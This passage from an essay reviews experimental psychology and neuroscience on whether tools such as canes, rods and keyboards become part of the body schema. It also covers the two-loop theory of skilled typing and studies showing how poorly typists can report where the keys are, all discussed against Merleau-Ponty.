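Long practice with a cane seems to leave a lasting effect that appears only when the cane is in the hand. This is close to Merleau-Ponty's claim that the space of the keyboard opens up when the typist sits down to type. But disability scholars have pointed out that cane users also listen to their canes, and years of listening for taps at the far end could produce the same effect without any change in the body schema.

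A similar experiment with 16 habitual mouse users compared sounds near the right hand with sounds near the computer screen. When participants sat at the computer without touching the mouse, they responded faster to a touch if the sound came from near the hand. When they used the mouse, or simply held it, this difference disappeared. With the left hand, which they rarely used for the mouse, they responded faster to a touch when the sound was near the hand, whether or not they were holding the mouse. The mouse therefore probably did not just draw their attention to the screen, though holding it in the unpractised hand may not have made them think of the pointer.

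The experiment used only two sound positions, so it can't show whether the zone stretched across the desk or gained a separate patch near the screen. The rake and mouse results also differ in a way that matters for Merleau-Ponty. Just holding the rake had no effect in the monkeys, but holding the mouse was enough to produce an effect in people who had used one for years, as holding a cane was in the blind participants.

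Experience with remote tools doesn't always extend peripersonal space. In *The Remapping of Peripersonal Space* (2022), it grew after people practised with a real tool but not after they practised with a virtual one. It can also grow without a tool. *Extending peripersonal space representation without tool-use* (2015) describes an experiment in which pairing touches on the hand with simultaneous sounds from far away was enough to extend it. The same touches and sounds had no effect when they were out of step.

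Typing involves many such pairings, since a finger feels a key go down at almost the same moment as a letter appears half a metre away. If someone tested typists by touching a fingertip while playing sounds near the screen, they might well find that the zone around the hands extended that far. This would show that the typist's brain had linked fingers and screen, perhaps only because the two so often change together. The test couldn't show that the brain had come to treat the keyboard as part of the body, because the keyboard is already inside the zone around the hands before anyone learns to type.

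### A longer arm or a shift of attention

In a related task, participants hold a tool in each hand, feel a buzz on a finger or thumb, and say which it was while ignoring a light that may mislead them. The light usually interferes more when it is nearer the hand. If lights at the far end of a tool begin to interfere as strongly as lights near the hand, one might conclude that the tool has extended the space around the hand.

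Holmes, Sanabria and colleagues (2007) offered a different explanation in *Tool-use*, based on five experiments with 120 people. When participants held a single tool on the right, lights on the right affected their judgements of touch more than lights on the left. When they held a tool in each hand, this difference disappeared. The researchers concluded that an actively held tool draws attention to the side where its tip is. Earlier experimenters had typically given people only one tool, so they could have mistaken this shift of attention for an extension of bodily space.

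Other experiments also fit badly with the idea that the nervous system simply treats a tool as a longer arm. In one, people worked with the tips, shafts or handles of two tools. After they used the tips or shafts, lights interfered more at the tips than halfway along the tools, although a longer arm should include the middle of the tool. In *Tool use moves the peri-personal space from the hand to the tip* (2023), people who had trained with a tool detected targets better near the tool but no longer near the hand.

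A shift of attention towards one side doesn't fully explain why a light interferes with a hand holding a tool. *The Embodiment of Objects*, a 2019 review, describes an experiment in which people held two golf clubs. When they crossed the clubs, a light on one side interfered more with the opposite hand, which held the club that ended near the light. So the interference depended on which hand held the club, at least when people used the clubs instead of just holding them.

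The evidence against extension is not strong. In a re-analysis of seven experiments with the touch-and-light task, tool use again didn't literally extend the space around the hand, but the effects were small and the experiments had little statistical power. The re-analysis ended with doubts about whether this task can settle the matter.

The attention explanation may be the more helpful of the two for understanding transparency. If using a tool automatically draws attention to the place where the tool does its work, that is roughly what Polanyi meant by attending from the handle to the far end, and it doesn't require the brain to treat the tool as part of the body. For a typist, that place would be the text rather than the keys. But noticing a light more quickly in a particular place is very different from thinking about the letter one is writing to a friend.

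### Reaching after using a tool

Some researchers have recorded how people reach for an object with the bare hand before and after using a tool for a while. If the body schema has taken in the tool, the arm should afterwards move as though it were longer.

Cardinali, Frassinetti and colleagues (2009), in *Tool-use induces morphological updating of the body schema*, found that after people used a mechanical grabber that lengthened the arm, they reached differently and pointed to touched places on the arm as though it had grown. Canzoneri, Ubaldi and colleagues (2013), in *Tool-use reshapes the boundaries of body and peripersonal space representations*, had people reach for distant objects with a one-metre tool. Afterwards, they perceived their forearm as longer and narrower, and the space they treated as near the hand extended along the tool.

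In The Scientist's article *Tool use alters brain's map of body*, the computational neuroscientist Michael Arbib suggested that the grabber users might have reached more slowly because they had lost confidence after putting the grabber down. He also thought the pointing test might reflect a change in how they perceived space rather than how they perceived their arm. Cardinali replied that the task was easy and needed no learning. Angelo Maravita, another neuroscientist, supported her, noting that only the features of the movement linked to arm size had changed. This seems a fair answer to Arbib's point about confidence, but not to his point about space.

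These experiments test the body schema more directly than the ones on sights and sounds do, but no one should make the same prediction about a keyboard, because a keyboard doesn't lengthen the arm. If typists reached for their coffee after an hour's typing exactly as they did before it, that wouldn't count against Merleau-Ponty, who thought they had incorporated an arrangement of places to press.

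### Feeling a tap on a rod

Scientific American's *The Brain Senses Touch beyond the Body* describes how the cognitive neuroscientist Luke Miller, playing with a curtain rod at home, realised that he could tell without looking where along its length it had hit something. In the laboratory version, a person holds one end of a rod, with the arm hidden from view, and indicates where along the rod an object touches it. People can do this along the whole length of the rod.

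In *A Somatosensory Computation That Unifies Limbs and Tools* (2023), Miller and his colleagues analysed how 38 people located touch on a 60-centimetre rod they were holding. They tested whether the brain combines estimates of the distance to each end of the rod, as it does for touch on the forearm. On the forearm, this makes people's judgements most precise near the elbow and wrist and least precise in between. They found the same pattern on the rod, with the best precision near the handle and the tip.

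*Somatosensory Cortex Efficiently Processes Touch Located Beyond the Body* (2019) adds evidence from electrical recordings at the scalp, in which the brain located touches on a rod and on the arm through similar stages of processing. A patient who had lost the sense of limb position but could still feel touch showed similar responses to touches on the rod. This suggests that the brain locates these touches from the rod's vibrations rather than from a sense of where the arm is.

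Makin and Krakauer find any similarity between arm and rod unsurprising, because whatever a person learns about the rod comes through receptors in the hand, and the brain deals with it as it deals with other signals from the hand. They add that the participants in the recording experiment had never used the stick as a tool. The objection has some force against the recordings but less against the pattern of precision, because touch receptors in the palm don't obviously explain why judgements get better again at the far tip.

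Longo, Forde and colleagues (2026), in *Precise tactile localization on tools in two dimensions*, replicated the rod result and extended it to a flat board. Twenty people held a 23-centimetre square board in one hand, out of sight, while an experimenter tapped it at 36 places, and they clicked on a picture of the board to show where they had felt each tap. The researchers plotted the judged positions against the real ones, where a slope of 1 would mean perfect scaling and a slope of 0 no ability at all. The average slope was 0.84 from side to side and 0.43 from near to far. In a second experiment, 18 people turned the forearm 90 degrees, and the difference between the two directions turned with the hand.

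A square board seems much more like a keyboard than a rod does, but these participants were holding the board, whereas a keyboard normally lies on a desk. Ujitoko and Kuroki (2022), in *Sinusoidal Vibration Source Localization in Two-Dimensional Space Around the Hand*, tested something closer to that arrangement. Ten people rested a hand on a rubber sheet while a device vibrated it at one of 24 places beyond the hand. The participants could tell the direction of the vibration but not its distance, and on average they placed it inside the area of their own hand. Longo and colleagues think that holding an object may engage processes that mere contact doesn't.

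If so, a typist probably doesn't feel the keyboard as a whole the way someone feels a held board. Typists hardly need to, because they press each key with the finger that feels it. The ability in these experiments is useful for detecting contact away from the hand.

### Litter pickers and their pickers

*Expert Tool Users Show Increased Differentiation between Visual Representations* (Schone, Maimon-Mor and colleagues, 2021) tested whether long practice with a tool makes the brain represent it more like a hand. The tool was a litter picker, a long-handled gripper. The researchers screened 52 volunteers, recruited seven who had used one for between six months and ten years, and compared them with 12 novices. Participants watched films of a hand, a litter picker or a pair of tongs grasping objects while a scanner recorded their brain activity. The researchers then measured how much the patterns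 of activity differed, mainly in a visual region that responds to both hands and tools.

The experts' brain activity patterns for hands and litter pickers were further apart than the novices', and this was true of five of the seven experts when the researchers compared them individually with the novices. The experts also separated hands from tongs more sharply, although the researchers hadn't asked how much they had used tongs. The differences were weaker in left parietal cortex, which is more closely involved in planning movements, but nothing there suggested that the picker had become more like a hand either. Makin and Krakauer report a similar result for 32 people with a missing hand who used artificial ones. The users' brains responded to an artificial hand less like a real hand than other people's brains did, even though an artificial hand seems the tool most likely to be treated as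 part of the body.

Schone and colleagues acknowledge that seven experts is a small group. Participants also watched films of a gripper in the scanner instead of using a tool, so the experiment tested recognition. A person can see that a gripper is not a hand and still handle it as easily as one. The experiment therefore counts against the idea that expertise makes tool and hand merge everywhere in the brain, but not against Merleau-Ponty's account of what a practised user can do. Makin and Krakauer think it would make sense for the brain to keep the two separate, since a tool works differently from a hand and needs its own kind of control. That applies even more to a keyboard, which neither looks nor moves like a hand.

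### Part of the body, but noticed

The rod and board experiments provide some of the best evidence that the brain handles touch on a tool as it handles touch on the body. Yet participants had to concentrate on the object to say where something had touched it, so the rod was far from phenomenally transparent. Litter pickers, by contrast, may work all morning thinking only about the litter, although their brains respond quite differently to a picking tool and a hand. Schone and colleagues didn't ask them what they attend to while working.

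Even proof that the brain treats the keys as part of the body wouldn't show that the typist had stopped noticing them, because people notice their own bodies too. A typist with a paper cut on the left middle finger, for example, notices that finger every time they type an E.

Makin and Krakauer say there is no strong scientific evidence for the intuition that a tool feels like an extension of the body. Their criticisms weaken the claim that the brain represents the tool as a body part. But reaction times and brain scans can't show whether the tool feels like one to the user unless researchers also find out what the user was aware of.

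## How a skilled typist turns words into keystrokes

Merleau-Ponty left open how the look of a word can call up the right movements without the typist spelling out the word or the movements. The psychologists Gordon Logan and Matthew Crump proposed an answer in *Hierarchical Control of Cognitive Processes* (2011). In their two-loop theory of typing, an outer loop produces the words, by composing or reading them, and checks the screen. An inner loop turns each word into keystrokes and monitors the fingers and keys. The typist can think in words because the inner loop handles the spelling.

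Any account of typing has to explain its speed. Logan and Crump report a mean of 68 words a minute for 800 student typists. At the conventional five characters per word, that is about 5.7 strokes a second, or one every 176 milliseconds. The psychologist Karl Lashley argued in 1951 that the gaps between rapid actions are too short for the feel of one action to trigger the next. If Lashley was right, typing can't be a chain of reflexes, a view Merleau-Ponty rejected on other grounds, and the typist must prepare later strokes while making the present one.

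### One word through both loops

Each loop follows a pattern that George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram called the test-operate-test-exit unit in *Plans and the Structure of Behavior* (1960). In their example, a carpenter checks whether a nail sticks up, hits it if it does, checks again, and stops when it is flush. Hitting the nail contains smaller units of the same kind, one for lifting the hammer and one for bringing it down. In typing, the whole inner loop is the "operate" step of the outer loop.

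Suppose the typist writing to a friend has settled on the word "sorry". The outer loop's goal is to have that word in the letter, and since it isn't on the screen yet, the loop passes it to the inner loop as a single unit. The inner loop finds the letters, and for each letter a key, a hand and a finger. A touch typist uses the left ring finger for S, the right ring finger for O, the left index finger for R and the right index finger for Y. According to *Pushing Typists Back on the Learning Curve* (Yamaguchi and Logan, 2014), a skilled typist activates these strokes together and then carries them out in order, with some overlap. While the left ring finger is pressing S, the right ring finger is already moving up to O and the left index finger towards R.

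If all the strokes are active at once, something has to keep them in order. In a computer simulation by David Rumelhart and Donald Norman (1982), each letter suppresses the letters after it. S starts out most active, and once the finger has pressed it, S drops out and O takes over. The waiting letters still move the hands toward their keys, which is why the movements overlap. One finger can't start its second press of R before it has finished the first, so Rumelhart and Norman added a separate instruction to double a letter. This would explain why people sometimes double the wrong one and type "soory".

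The inner loop checks its result by touch, using the edges of the keys, their resistance and the position of the fingers. The outer loop checks its result by sight. If the typist meant to write "sorry" and sees "sory" on the screen, they go back to correct it. Because the two checks rely on different evidence, experimenters can make them disagree by showing letters on the screen that differ from those typed.

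### Why words, and not sentences or letters

Typists copy text with its words in random order about as fast as normal prose, but they slow down considerably when the letters within each word are in random order. So copying speed depends a good deal on familiar words and very little on whether the sentences make sense. Someone composing their own text, however, needs the sentence to choose the next word.

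Copy typists also type faster when they can see more of the text ahead, but only up to about eight characters. That is longer than the average word, so they probably start on the next word while their fingers are finishing the current one.

Crump and Logan (2010) studied how typists turn one word into several letters. They briefly showed typists a string of letters and then asked them to type a single letter. After a real word, typists were quicker to type any letter it contained, wherever it stood in the word. After a string that wasn't a word, they were quicker to type only its first letter. Seeing "sorry" evidently prepares typists to type the Y as well as the S.

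Electrical recordings from the brain also show that skilled typists begin to prepare several keystrokes before making the first. Just before someone moves a hand, electrical activity is stronger over the opposite side of the brain, a difference called the lateralized readiness potential. Logan, A. E. Miller and D. L. Strayer (2011) found that in skilled typists this signal depended on the hands that would type the later letters as well as on the hand about to type the first.

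In *From Thought to Action*, Zhang, Lévy and colleagues (2025) recorded the magnetic or electrical brain activity of 35 skilled typists as they read a short sentence, held it in memory and then typed it. The researchers then tested what a linear decoder could extract from the signals at each moment. Before a word was typed, the decoder could pick up its context first, then the word itself, its syllables and its letters. After the word, the letters faded first and the context last. An average key press lasted about a tenth of a second, but the decoder could pick up the letter from 480 milliseconds before the press until 640 milliseconds after the release. At some moments it could pick up five successive letters at once. The pattern of activity that carried each letter kept changing, which may be how the brain avoids mixing up neighbouring letters.

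The two-loop theory would lead us to expect this order, and five letters at once is hard to reconcile with a typist who deals with one letter at a time. But letters in real words partly predict each other, so a decoder that detects one letter may get some information about its neighbours. Syllables also turned up between words and letters, where the two-loop theory has no level.

### Timing the two loops

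In the standard experiment, a typist sees one word and types it as fast as possible. The experimenter measures the response time, from when the word appears to the first key press, and the interkeystroke interval, the time between successive key presses. If the theory is right, the response time covers the outer loop plus one round of the inner loop, and the intervals reflect the inner loop alone. For a beginner who looks up each letter separately, both measures would include both loops.

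Yamaguchi and Logan used this difference to look for chunking, the grouping of several elements into one unit. Scrambling the letters of a word should prevent chunking and so make an expert work more like a beginner. In each of two experiments, 24 touch typists typed words and scrambled words of three to five letters.

| What the researchers measured | Words | Scrambled words |
|---|---|---|
| Response time | 636 ms | 774 ms |
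| Interkeystroke interval | 121 ms | 168 ms |
| Extra response time for each added letter | 15 ms | 35 ms |
| Extra interkeystroke interval for each added letter | 1 ms | 17 ms |
| Errors in recalling digits (second experiment) | 7.6% | 19.1% |

Typists made the later strokes at the same pace however long a real word was, but each added letter slowed those strokes in scrambled words. The researchers also drew white lines over some strings to make them harder to read. This delayed the first stroke for both kinds of word, but it reliably lengthened the intervals between strokes only for scrambled ones. Typists apparently read a real word once and a scrambled one in pieces as they typed. The result is statistically sound, but the difference is small, since the lines added 9 milliseconds per interval for scrambled words and 4 for real ones.

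In the second experiment, typists had to remember five digits while typing, either the same digit five times or five different ones. The harder memory task delayed the start of a real word by 100 milliseconds. Once the typist had started, though, the average interval between keystrokes was 149 milliseconds instead of 147, and errors didn't increase. For scrambled words, the harder task raised the error rate from about 7 to 17 per cent. So the memory that holds digits was involved in starting a real word but hardly at all in typing the rest of it. Consistent with this, L. H. Shaffer (1975) found that a typist could recite nursery rhymes while copying an unrelated text at nearly full speed, though he tested only one typist.

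### Where the timing method fails

The method assumes that the outer loop has finished with a word before the typist starts typing it, but several findings suggest that this isn't always so. *Cascaded processing in written compound word production* (2015) reports that typists retrieve a compound word as a whole but fully prepare only its first syllable before they begin. They plan the rest while typing, so the later intervals between keystrokes include some planning time. However, *When does word frequency influence written production?* (2013) found that differences in planning a word did not carry over into its execution in typing, although they do in speech. Its explanation is that people have practised typing much less than speaking and may have no capacity to spare for planning and typing at the same time.

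Psychologists still disagree about how separate the stages are. According to *The influence of prime characteristics in semantic priming* (2026), modular theories hold that meaning plays no part in execution, so they predict that seeing a related word beforehand will speed up only the first keystroke. Interactive theories allow meaning to affect the later strokes as well.

The loops run side by side, so a delay in one may also have no visible effect if that loop would have been waiting for the other anyway. Yamaguchi and Logan call this waiting time "cognitive slack". They think it explains why the gap between words and scrambled words shrinks on a projected keyboard with no real keys, which slows typing badly but leaves the word chunks intact.

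The problem is worse when people write their own text, because no word appears on the screen from which to time them. Writers pause longer before a sentence than before a word, and longer before a word than within one, which suggests that they plan before they type, but they also seem to plan while typing. *Lookback supports semi-parallel, just-in-time processing in second language written composition* (2025) cites a study of students writing on familiar topics, in which 71 per cent of the pauses before a sentence lasted less than a second. That is too short to plan a whole sentence, so the writers must have done much of the planning while typing the previous one. If the outer loop can work that far ahead, a pause between words is a poor measure of how long it takes to choose a word.

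### Pushing experts back towards the beginning

Most adults learned to type as children, so comparing experts with beginners usually also means comparing adults with children. Researchers can avoid this by disrupting experts' skill instead, but that doesn't turn the experts into beginners. The typists in the scrambled-word experiment couldn't rely on familiar words, but they could still find the keys. Within a string, they typed a stroke every 168 milliseconds, roughly the pace at which Logan and Crump's average student copied ordinary text.

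According to Yamaguchi and Logan, typing relies on three sets of learned associations: between words and letters, between letters and keys, and between keys and finger movements. Scrambling disables the first. In a companion paper, also titled *Pushing Typists Back on the Learning Curve*, Yamaguchi and Logan (2014) moved one key, such as R, and covered the labels on all the keys to disable the link between that letter and its key. An English typist using a French keyboard faces a larger version of the same change.

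Typists started a word later when it contained the moved key, by 178 milliseconds if that key was the first letter and by 69 milliseconds if it was the fifth. The delay for the fifth letter suggests that they were preparing later letters before pressing the first key. The delays shrank with practice on a small set of words. When the typists then typed new words containing the moved R, the extra time at that key rose by 67 milliseconds, though it stayed 56 milliseconds below its level at the start of training. About half of what they had learned was therefore specific to the practised words, which may partly explain why a typist on a French keyboard keeps typing "qnd" for "and".

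Research on people as they learn suggests that chunking doesn't depend on language. In *C-SMB 2.0*, Verwey (2023) reviewed more than 25 years of experiments in which people practise arbitrary sequences of six or seven key presses. After about 500 repetitions, they tend to split longer sequences into segments of about four presses, with some presses less than a tenth of a second apart. Many can't fully report the order of the keys they have just learned to press. In *Acquisition process of typing skill using hierarchical materials in the Japanese language*, Ashitaka and Shimada (2014) trained unskilled typists on a new keyboard with only eight keys. They varied whether the Japanese characters shared letters when typed, which affected the timing of the vowel keys mainly early in learning.

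Most laboratory evidence for the two loops comes from touch typists, but most people today taught themselves to type. Pinet, Zielinski and colleagues (2022), in *Typing expertise in a large student population*, tested 1,301 students in France, of whom only 17 reported any formal training. They compared the best and worst typists on features that the two-loop theory associates with expertise, such as how much the interval between keystrokes depends on how common the letter pair is. The groups differed more in degree than in kind, so the inner loop may develop gradually and without instruction. But these students had been typing for nearly ten years on average, so even the slowest may have had a working inner loop, and the study can't show what happens before one forms.

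Self-taught typing may also differ in how the movements overlap. Older research found that people type letter pairs faster when they alternate hands, presumably because one hand can move while the other presses a key. *Are fluent letter dyads really fluent?* (2025) found no such advantage when Italian students typed in their own way. When they had to use the textbook fingers, they typed one-handed pairs faster. The times ran from the start of each trial to the second key press, so they included the time taken to start typing, and the result doesn't overturn the older findings for continuous text. But it suggests that trained touch typists may not be a good model for everyone.

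### Could one network do it all?

The account so far assumes that typists have something like separate levels of control. The rival view is that the levels are in the language, which is made of sentences, words and letters, and that the mechanism that produces typing needn't have matching levels.

Botvinick and Plaut, in *Doing Without Schema Hierarchies* (2004), made this case for everyday routines such as making coffee. They trained a recurrent network, which chooses each action from the current input and a trace of its previous state. No part of the network stands for "make coffee" or "add sugar", yet it learns to perform the steps in order. A similar network could perhaps type "sorry" with no unit for the word. Cooper and Shallice, in *Hierarchical schemas and goals in the control of sequential behavior* (2006), compared the network with their own hierarchical model and defended the traditional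 view that goals and schemas (stored plans for a kind of action) help cause what people do. Botvinick and Plaut, in *Such Stuff as Habits Are Made On* (2006), replied that their critics had mistaken superficial details of the network for basic theoretical commitments.

If typing is a simple chain, each stroke depends on the strokes before it, so the letter after R should not affect how fast a typist presses R. If the typist activates the word as a unit, the letters on both sides should matter. In the last of their moved-key experiments, Yamaguchi and Logan trained typists on certain letter pairs and then gave them new words. Typists took 60 milliseconds longer to press the moved key when it formed a new pair with the letter before it than when that pair was familiar. For the pair formed with the letter after it, the difference was 28 milliseconds. Both effects were statistically reliable,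 and the researchers took them as support for hierarchical control.

The experiment counts against a pure chain. It is weaker evidence against recurrent networks, because a network that receives the whole word could use the coming letters as well as the past ones. Yamaguchi and Logan say that the two approaches are compatible, and that chaining may explain why the preceding letter seemed to matter more. The decoding results of Zhang and colleagues don't settle the dispute. They show that information about the word is present in the brain before information about its letters, but a single network could also contain that information without a separate word-level controller.

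Familiar letter sequences may explain some of what the theory attributes to words, since scrambling a word also breaks up its common letter pairs. Behmer and Crump tested 400 typists online and found that a typist's speed was related to how strongly letter-sequence frequency affected their keystrokes. They thought ordinary memory processes could produce this pattern.

Logan's later work moves some way towards the network view. In his context retrieval and updating model (2018), the typist's current context consists of a goal, such as typing "dog", and the strokes made so far. The typist matches this context against stored ones, and the best match determines the next key. That key then becomes part of the context for the next match. The sequence runs by itself until the word is finished, much as it would in a recurrent network, but it can't begin until something sets the goal. The model therefore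 retains one part of the hierarchy, the word as a starting instruction. The evidence seems to support this part best, since the memory task delayed the start of a word but didn't affect the later strokes.

### Keys that the typist selects without thinking of them

The theory partly supports both Merleau-Ponty and his opponents. When the typist writes "sorry", the inner loop selects the R key, assigns a finger to it and checks the result by touch. The outer loop deals only with the word. The typist's intention can therefore leave out the keys, as Merleau-Ponty said, while another process in the same person handles them one by one, which he was inclined to deny. The timing experiments don't settle whether selecting a key counts as representing it.

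According to the theory, the inner loop controls every keystroke, so no keyboard is functionally transparent if that requires the user to devote no control to the tool. It would be more useful to count only the control that a person could otherwise devote to the task. The digit experiment suggests a way to measure this. Remembering five different digits barely affected the strokes within a familiar word, so the keyboard is close to functionally transparent for those strokes. It would be much less transparent when the same typist typed a scrambled word or an unfamiliar surname.

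Logan and Crump's theory is about processes, so it doesn't establish phenomenal transparency unless we also assume that the outer loop corresponds to what the typist is aware of. There is some reason to assume this, since skilled typists are poor at saying where the keys are and slow down when they have to type only the letters that belong to one hand. But the match is unlikely to be exact. A typist may notice a doubled letter on the screen, delete it and carry on without remembering it, even though the theory places that check in the outer loop.

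## What typists know about where their keys are

Merleau-Ponty says that a person can know how to type without being able to indicate where the letters are. In *What skilled typists don't know about the QWERTY keyboard* (Snyder, Ashitaka and colleagues, 2013), 100 people averaged 72 words a minute at 94 per cent accuracy on a short typing test. They then had 80 seconds to write the letters onto a blank keyboard. On average, they put 57 per cent of the letters in the right place and 22 per cent in the wrong place, and left out the rest.

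The typists placed about 15 letters correctly, or 57 per cent of the alphabet. *Study gives new meaning to ‘let your fingers do the walking’*, Vanderbilt University's press release for the experiment, says that "you don’t know what your fingers are really doing". That goes too far, since someone filling in the letters at random would get only one right on average. The typists knew a good deal about the layout, though much less than typing seems to require.

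The gap is probably wider than 57 against 94 per cent. Stockner, Mazzoni and Ianì (2024), in *Exploring the Discrepancy between Explicit and Implicit Keyboard Memory*, used the same typing measure and explain that it counts words containing errors, not wrong keystrokes. A five-letter word takes five keystrokes, so if errors are independent, typists who get 94 per cent of five-letter words right must get nearly 99 per cent of keystrokes right.

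### Easier questions, and a new keyboard

Filling in a whole keyboard against the clock is a hard memory test, and people often know things they can't recall on demand. So Snyder and colleagues also tried cued recall, which asks about one key at a time. According to a press account quoted in The Dish's *Keyboard Consciousness* (2013), a program highlighted a key and the participant named its letter. Participants were right about 55 per cent of the time on the first try, and just over 65 per cent if they could mime typing on the picture. Behmer and Crump, citing the same study, give 79 per cent for cued recall. The 55 and 79 per cent figures may count different things, such as first tries and all tries, but both are well below typing accuracy. Snyder and colleagues also used a recognition test, in which people judge an answer instead of producing one. They concluded from the three tests that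 typists' explicit knowledge of the keys is "incomplete and inaccurate".

Perhaps typists once knew the layout and have forgotten it. According to the standard theory of skill, beginners attend to each step and hold the details in mind, but the details fade as practice makes the steps automatic. *Mobile Typing as a Window into Sensorimotor and Cognitive Function*, a 2025 review, still describes people as consciously memorising where the keys are when they start learning to type on a phone. If the theory is right, beginners should know the layout better than experts do.

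Snyder and colleagues tested this by having 24 skilled typists complete a touch-typing tutorial for the Dvorak layout, which puts most letters in different places, and then fill in a blank Dvorak keyboard. The typists placed 17 letters correctly on average. The researchers found no difference between the typists' explicit knowledge of this keyboard after about two hours and of the ordinary one after about 12 years. Logan, who supervised the work, drew the strong conclusion that we can't know much about the keys "because we don’t consciously learn how to do it in the first place".

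The result counts against the idea that learners begin with a complete picture of the keyboard and gradually lose it. But learning 17 letters in two hours is fast, and only A and M are in the same place on a Dvorak keyboard as on a QWERTY one, so the typists evidently learned a good part of the layout in a form they could report. Logan recalled that memorising the keyboard was one of the first assignments in his boyhood typing classes. It seems safer to say that people can become skilled without ever learning the whole layout explicitly than that they learn none of it that way.

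Stockner and colleagues repeated the comparison in Turin with 20 young adults, but hid the letters on the keyboard during the typing test. In the earlier test the letters were visible, so typists could have looked them up. The Turin participants typed two short paragraphs and still got 83 per cent of the words right. When the experimenter showed them a letter and asked where it was, they were right 46 per cent of the time. They located A correctly in 95 per cent of cases and U in only 20 per cent. Of 225 wrong answers, 90 were for a neighbouring key in the same row, 21 were for a neighbouring key in another row, and 114 were further away.

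Common letters make up most of any text. To check whether the typists knew those letters better, the researchers weighted each letter by how often it appeared in the paragraphs. The typists' score for explicit knowledge rose only from 46 to 50 per cent, and the difference was not statistically significant. The knowledge they could report therefore can't have been the main thing guiding their fingers.

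The two kinds of knowledge may still be connected. In Turin, people who could recall more letter positions also typed more accurately (a correlation of 0.55), whereas Snyder and colleagues had found no such relation. But the Turin group typed only 25 words a minute, about one keystroke every half second. That is long enough to think about where a letter is, so their typing test may have partly measured explicit knowledge.

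### Asking the fingers

Liu, Crump and Logan (2010) tested skilled typists' knowledge of the layout by naming two letters and asking in which direction one lay from the other. One group imagined the keyboard, another could look at it, and a third typed the two letters with the keys hidden before answering. On average, the typists who imagined the keyboard were off by 47 degrees, those who could see it by 28, and those who typed by 23.

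Pure guessing would give an average error of 90 degrees, since an answer can be wrong by anything from 0 to 180. The typists who could only imagine the keyboard were off by 47 degrees, roughly the error of pointing diagonally up to the right for a key directly to the right, so they had a rough idea of the layout. The group that could see the keyboard was still off by 28 degrees, so much of the error comes from judging and reporting an angle rather than from memory. Only the remaining 19 degrees or so of the imagining group's error can reflect what they didn't know.

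The typing group did at least as well as the people who were looking at the keys. Typists who can't say where P is relative to W can find out by typing both letters and noticing where their fingers went. Using their skill this way gives them explicit knowledge they lacked before. The participants who mimed on a picture seem to have gained a little in the same way.

Ianì, Stockner and Mazzoni (2024), in *Explicit and implicit memory for the QWERTY keyboard*, found signs that the hands help people remember where keys are, even when they aren't typing. People were worse at locating letters while tapping with their hands and arms than while tapping with their legs and feet. The researchers think people answer partly by simulating the movement of typing, which is harder when the hands are busy. In another experiment, pointing to the key was no more accurate than naming it aloud. This fits the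 explanation, since pointing at a key isn't the movement that typists have practised. So some of the 57 per cent that typists can report may come from the fingers, and tests of explicit knowledge may not measure a separate store of facts.

### Putting a number on the difference

Liu and colleagues also estimated that explicit knowledge of key locations has an error of 28 millimetres, about one and a half keys, compared with 4.2 millimetres for the fingers. The first error is about 6.7 times as large.

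A keyboard records which key went down, not where on the key the finger landed, so any figure for the fingers depends on a model of how they miss. Suppose that landing points scatter around the centre of the intended key in a bell curve, equally and independently from side to side and from front to back. Keys on a standard keyboard are about 19 millimetres apart, so a finger hits the right key if it lands within 9.5 millimetres of the centre in both directions. The share of correct strokes is then

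P = (2Φ(9.5/σ) − 1)²

where σ is the standard deviation of the scatter in millimetres and Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations above its mean. With σ at 4.2, about 97.6 per cent of strokes are close enough in each direction and about 95 per cent in both, which is roughly the accuracy of a skilled typist.

This model treats every error as bad aim, but typists also swap letters or double the wrong one. Someone who types "soory" for "sorry" has hit every key squarely. Allowing for such errors, the fingers' scatter would be less than 4.2 millimetres. It would also be less if the usual accuracy figure refers to words rather than keystrokes. Nearly 99 per cent of keystrokes would then be correct, which lowers the scatter to about 3.5 millimetres and raises the factor to 8.

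Other assumptions make explicit knowledge look worse than it is. When someone judges where one key lies from another, their answer combines their errors about both keys. If the two errors are independent and equally large, an error of 28 millimetres in the relative position means an error of about 20 millimetres for each key, and the factor drops below 5. Some of the 28 millimetres must also come from the difficulty of expressing spatial judgements, which people had even with the keyboard in front of them. Typists also have help while typing that they lack when answering questions, because they can feel the edges of the keys and start from keys they have just pressed.

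So the figure of 6.7 could easily be 5 or 8. It compares how people perform in two situations, and the fingers' advantage may come as much from touch and sight as from memory.

### A map of the keyboard or a set of routes

Behmer and Crump tested how well people type without that help. They put a cardboard box over the keyboard and the typist's hands, hid the typed letters from the screen, and had people type five-letter strings. Some were English words, others were made-up strings with letter pairs common in English, and the rest were random letters. Across two experiments, they analysed data from 70 typists, who averaged about 65 words a minute.

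The typists made errors 5 to 7 per cent of the time when they could see the keyboard. Under the box, the error rate rose to 41 per cent for words and wordlike strings and 47 per cent for random strings. The typists were thus right about 59 per cent of the time, hardly better than the people who filled in a blank keyboard with a pen. The formula above would give a scatter of about 8 millimetres, nearly twice the estimate for ordinary typing, so precision, measured as inverse variance, would fall by a factor of about 3.5. The true drop may be larger, since the researchers excluded 17 other participants who made too few correct responses under the box.

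Typists were no more accurate on real words than on wordlike strings, so they apparently don't rely on the whole word to find keys. They made more errors on letters that are rare in English. Random strings contain more of these letters, which explains part of their difficulty. But nine of the 21 letters that the researchers could compare were harder to hit in a random string than in a word.

Behmer and Crump think the inner loop relies on learned procedures for striking particular keys, each of which improves with use. They concluded that it doesn't consult anything like a picture of the keyboard. They compare this with finding one's way around a town. A person can know for years how to walk from the station to the office and from the office to the café without knowing which direction the café is from the station.

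They offer two arguments against a map. A map should also help typists fill in a blank keyboard or judge directions, and typists are poor at both. And a map should show rare letters as clearly as common ones, but typists know the rare ones less well. The first argument assumes that typists could use the map for other tasks. The two-loop theory gives no reason to expect this, since it says that the outer loop doesn't know how the inner loop does its work. A typist could have a map that is usable only for typing. The evidence about rare letters is harder to explain away, although a map could be more precise for the keys the typist uses most.

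The box also hides the hands, and even a typist who knew exactly where every key was would miss if they didn't know where their hands were. In the second experiment, the typists checked before each string that their hands were on the home row, the middle row where touch typists rest their fingers, and random strings were still harder. In another condition, they could see their hands and the keys, with stickers over the letters, and they made fewer errors than under the box. So some of the errors under the box probably came from trouble locating their hands.

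The Turin experiments suggest that typists find a key more reliably when they reach it from a previous one. People typing single letters on a keyboard with hidden labels hit the right key 55 per cent of the time, while people typing paragraphs got 83 per cent of whole words right. These were two different groups of 20, and the single-letter instructions asked people to press the key where they *thought* the letter was, which encourages them to reason it out. Still, the result is what one would expect if typists know routes between keys, because a single letter has no previous key to start from.

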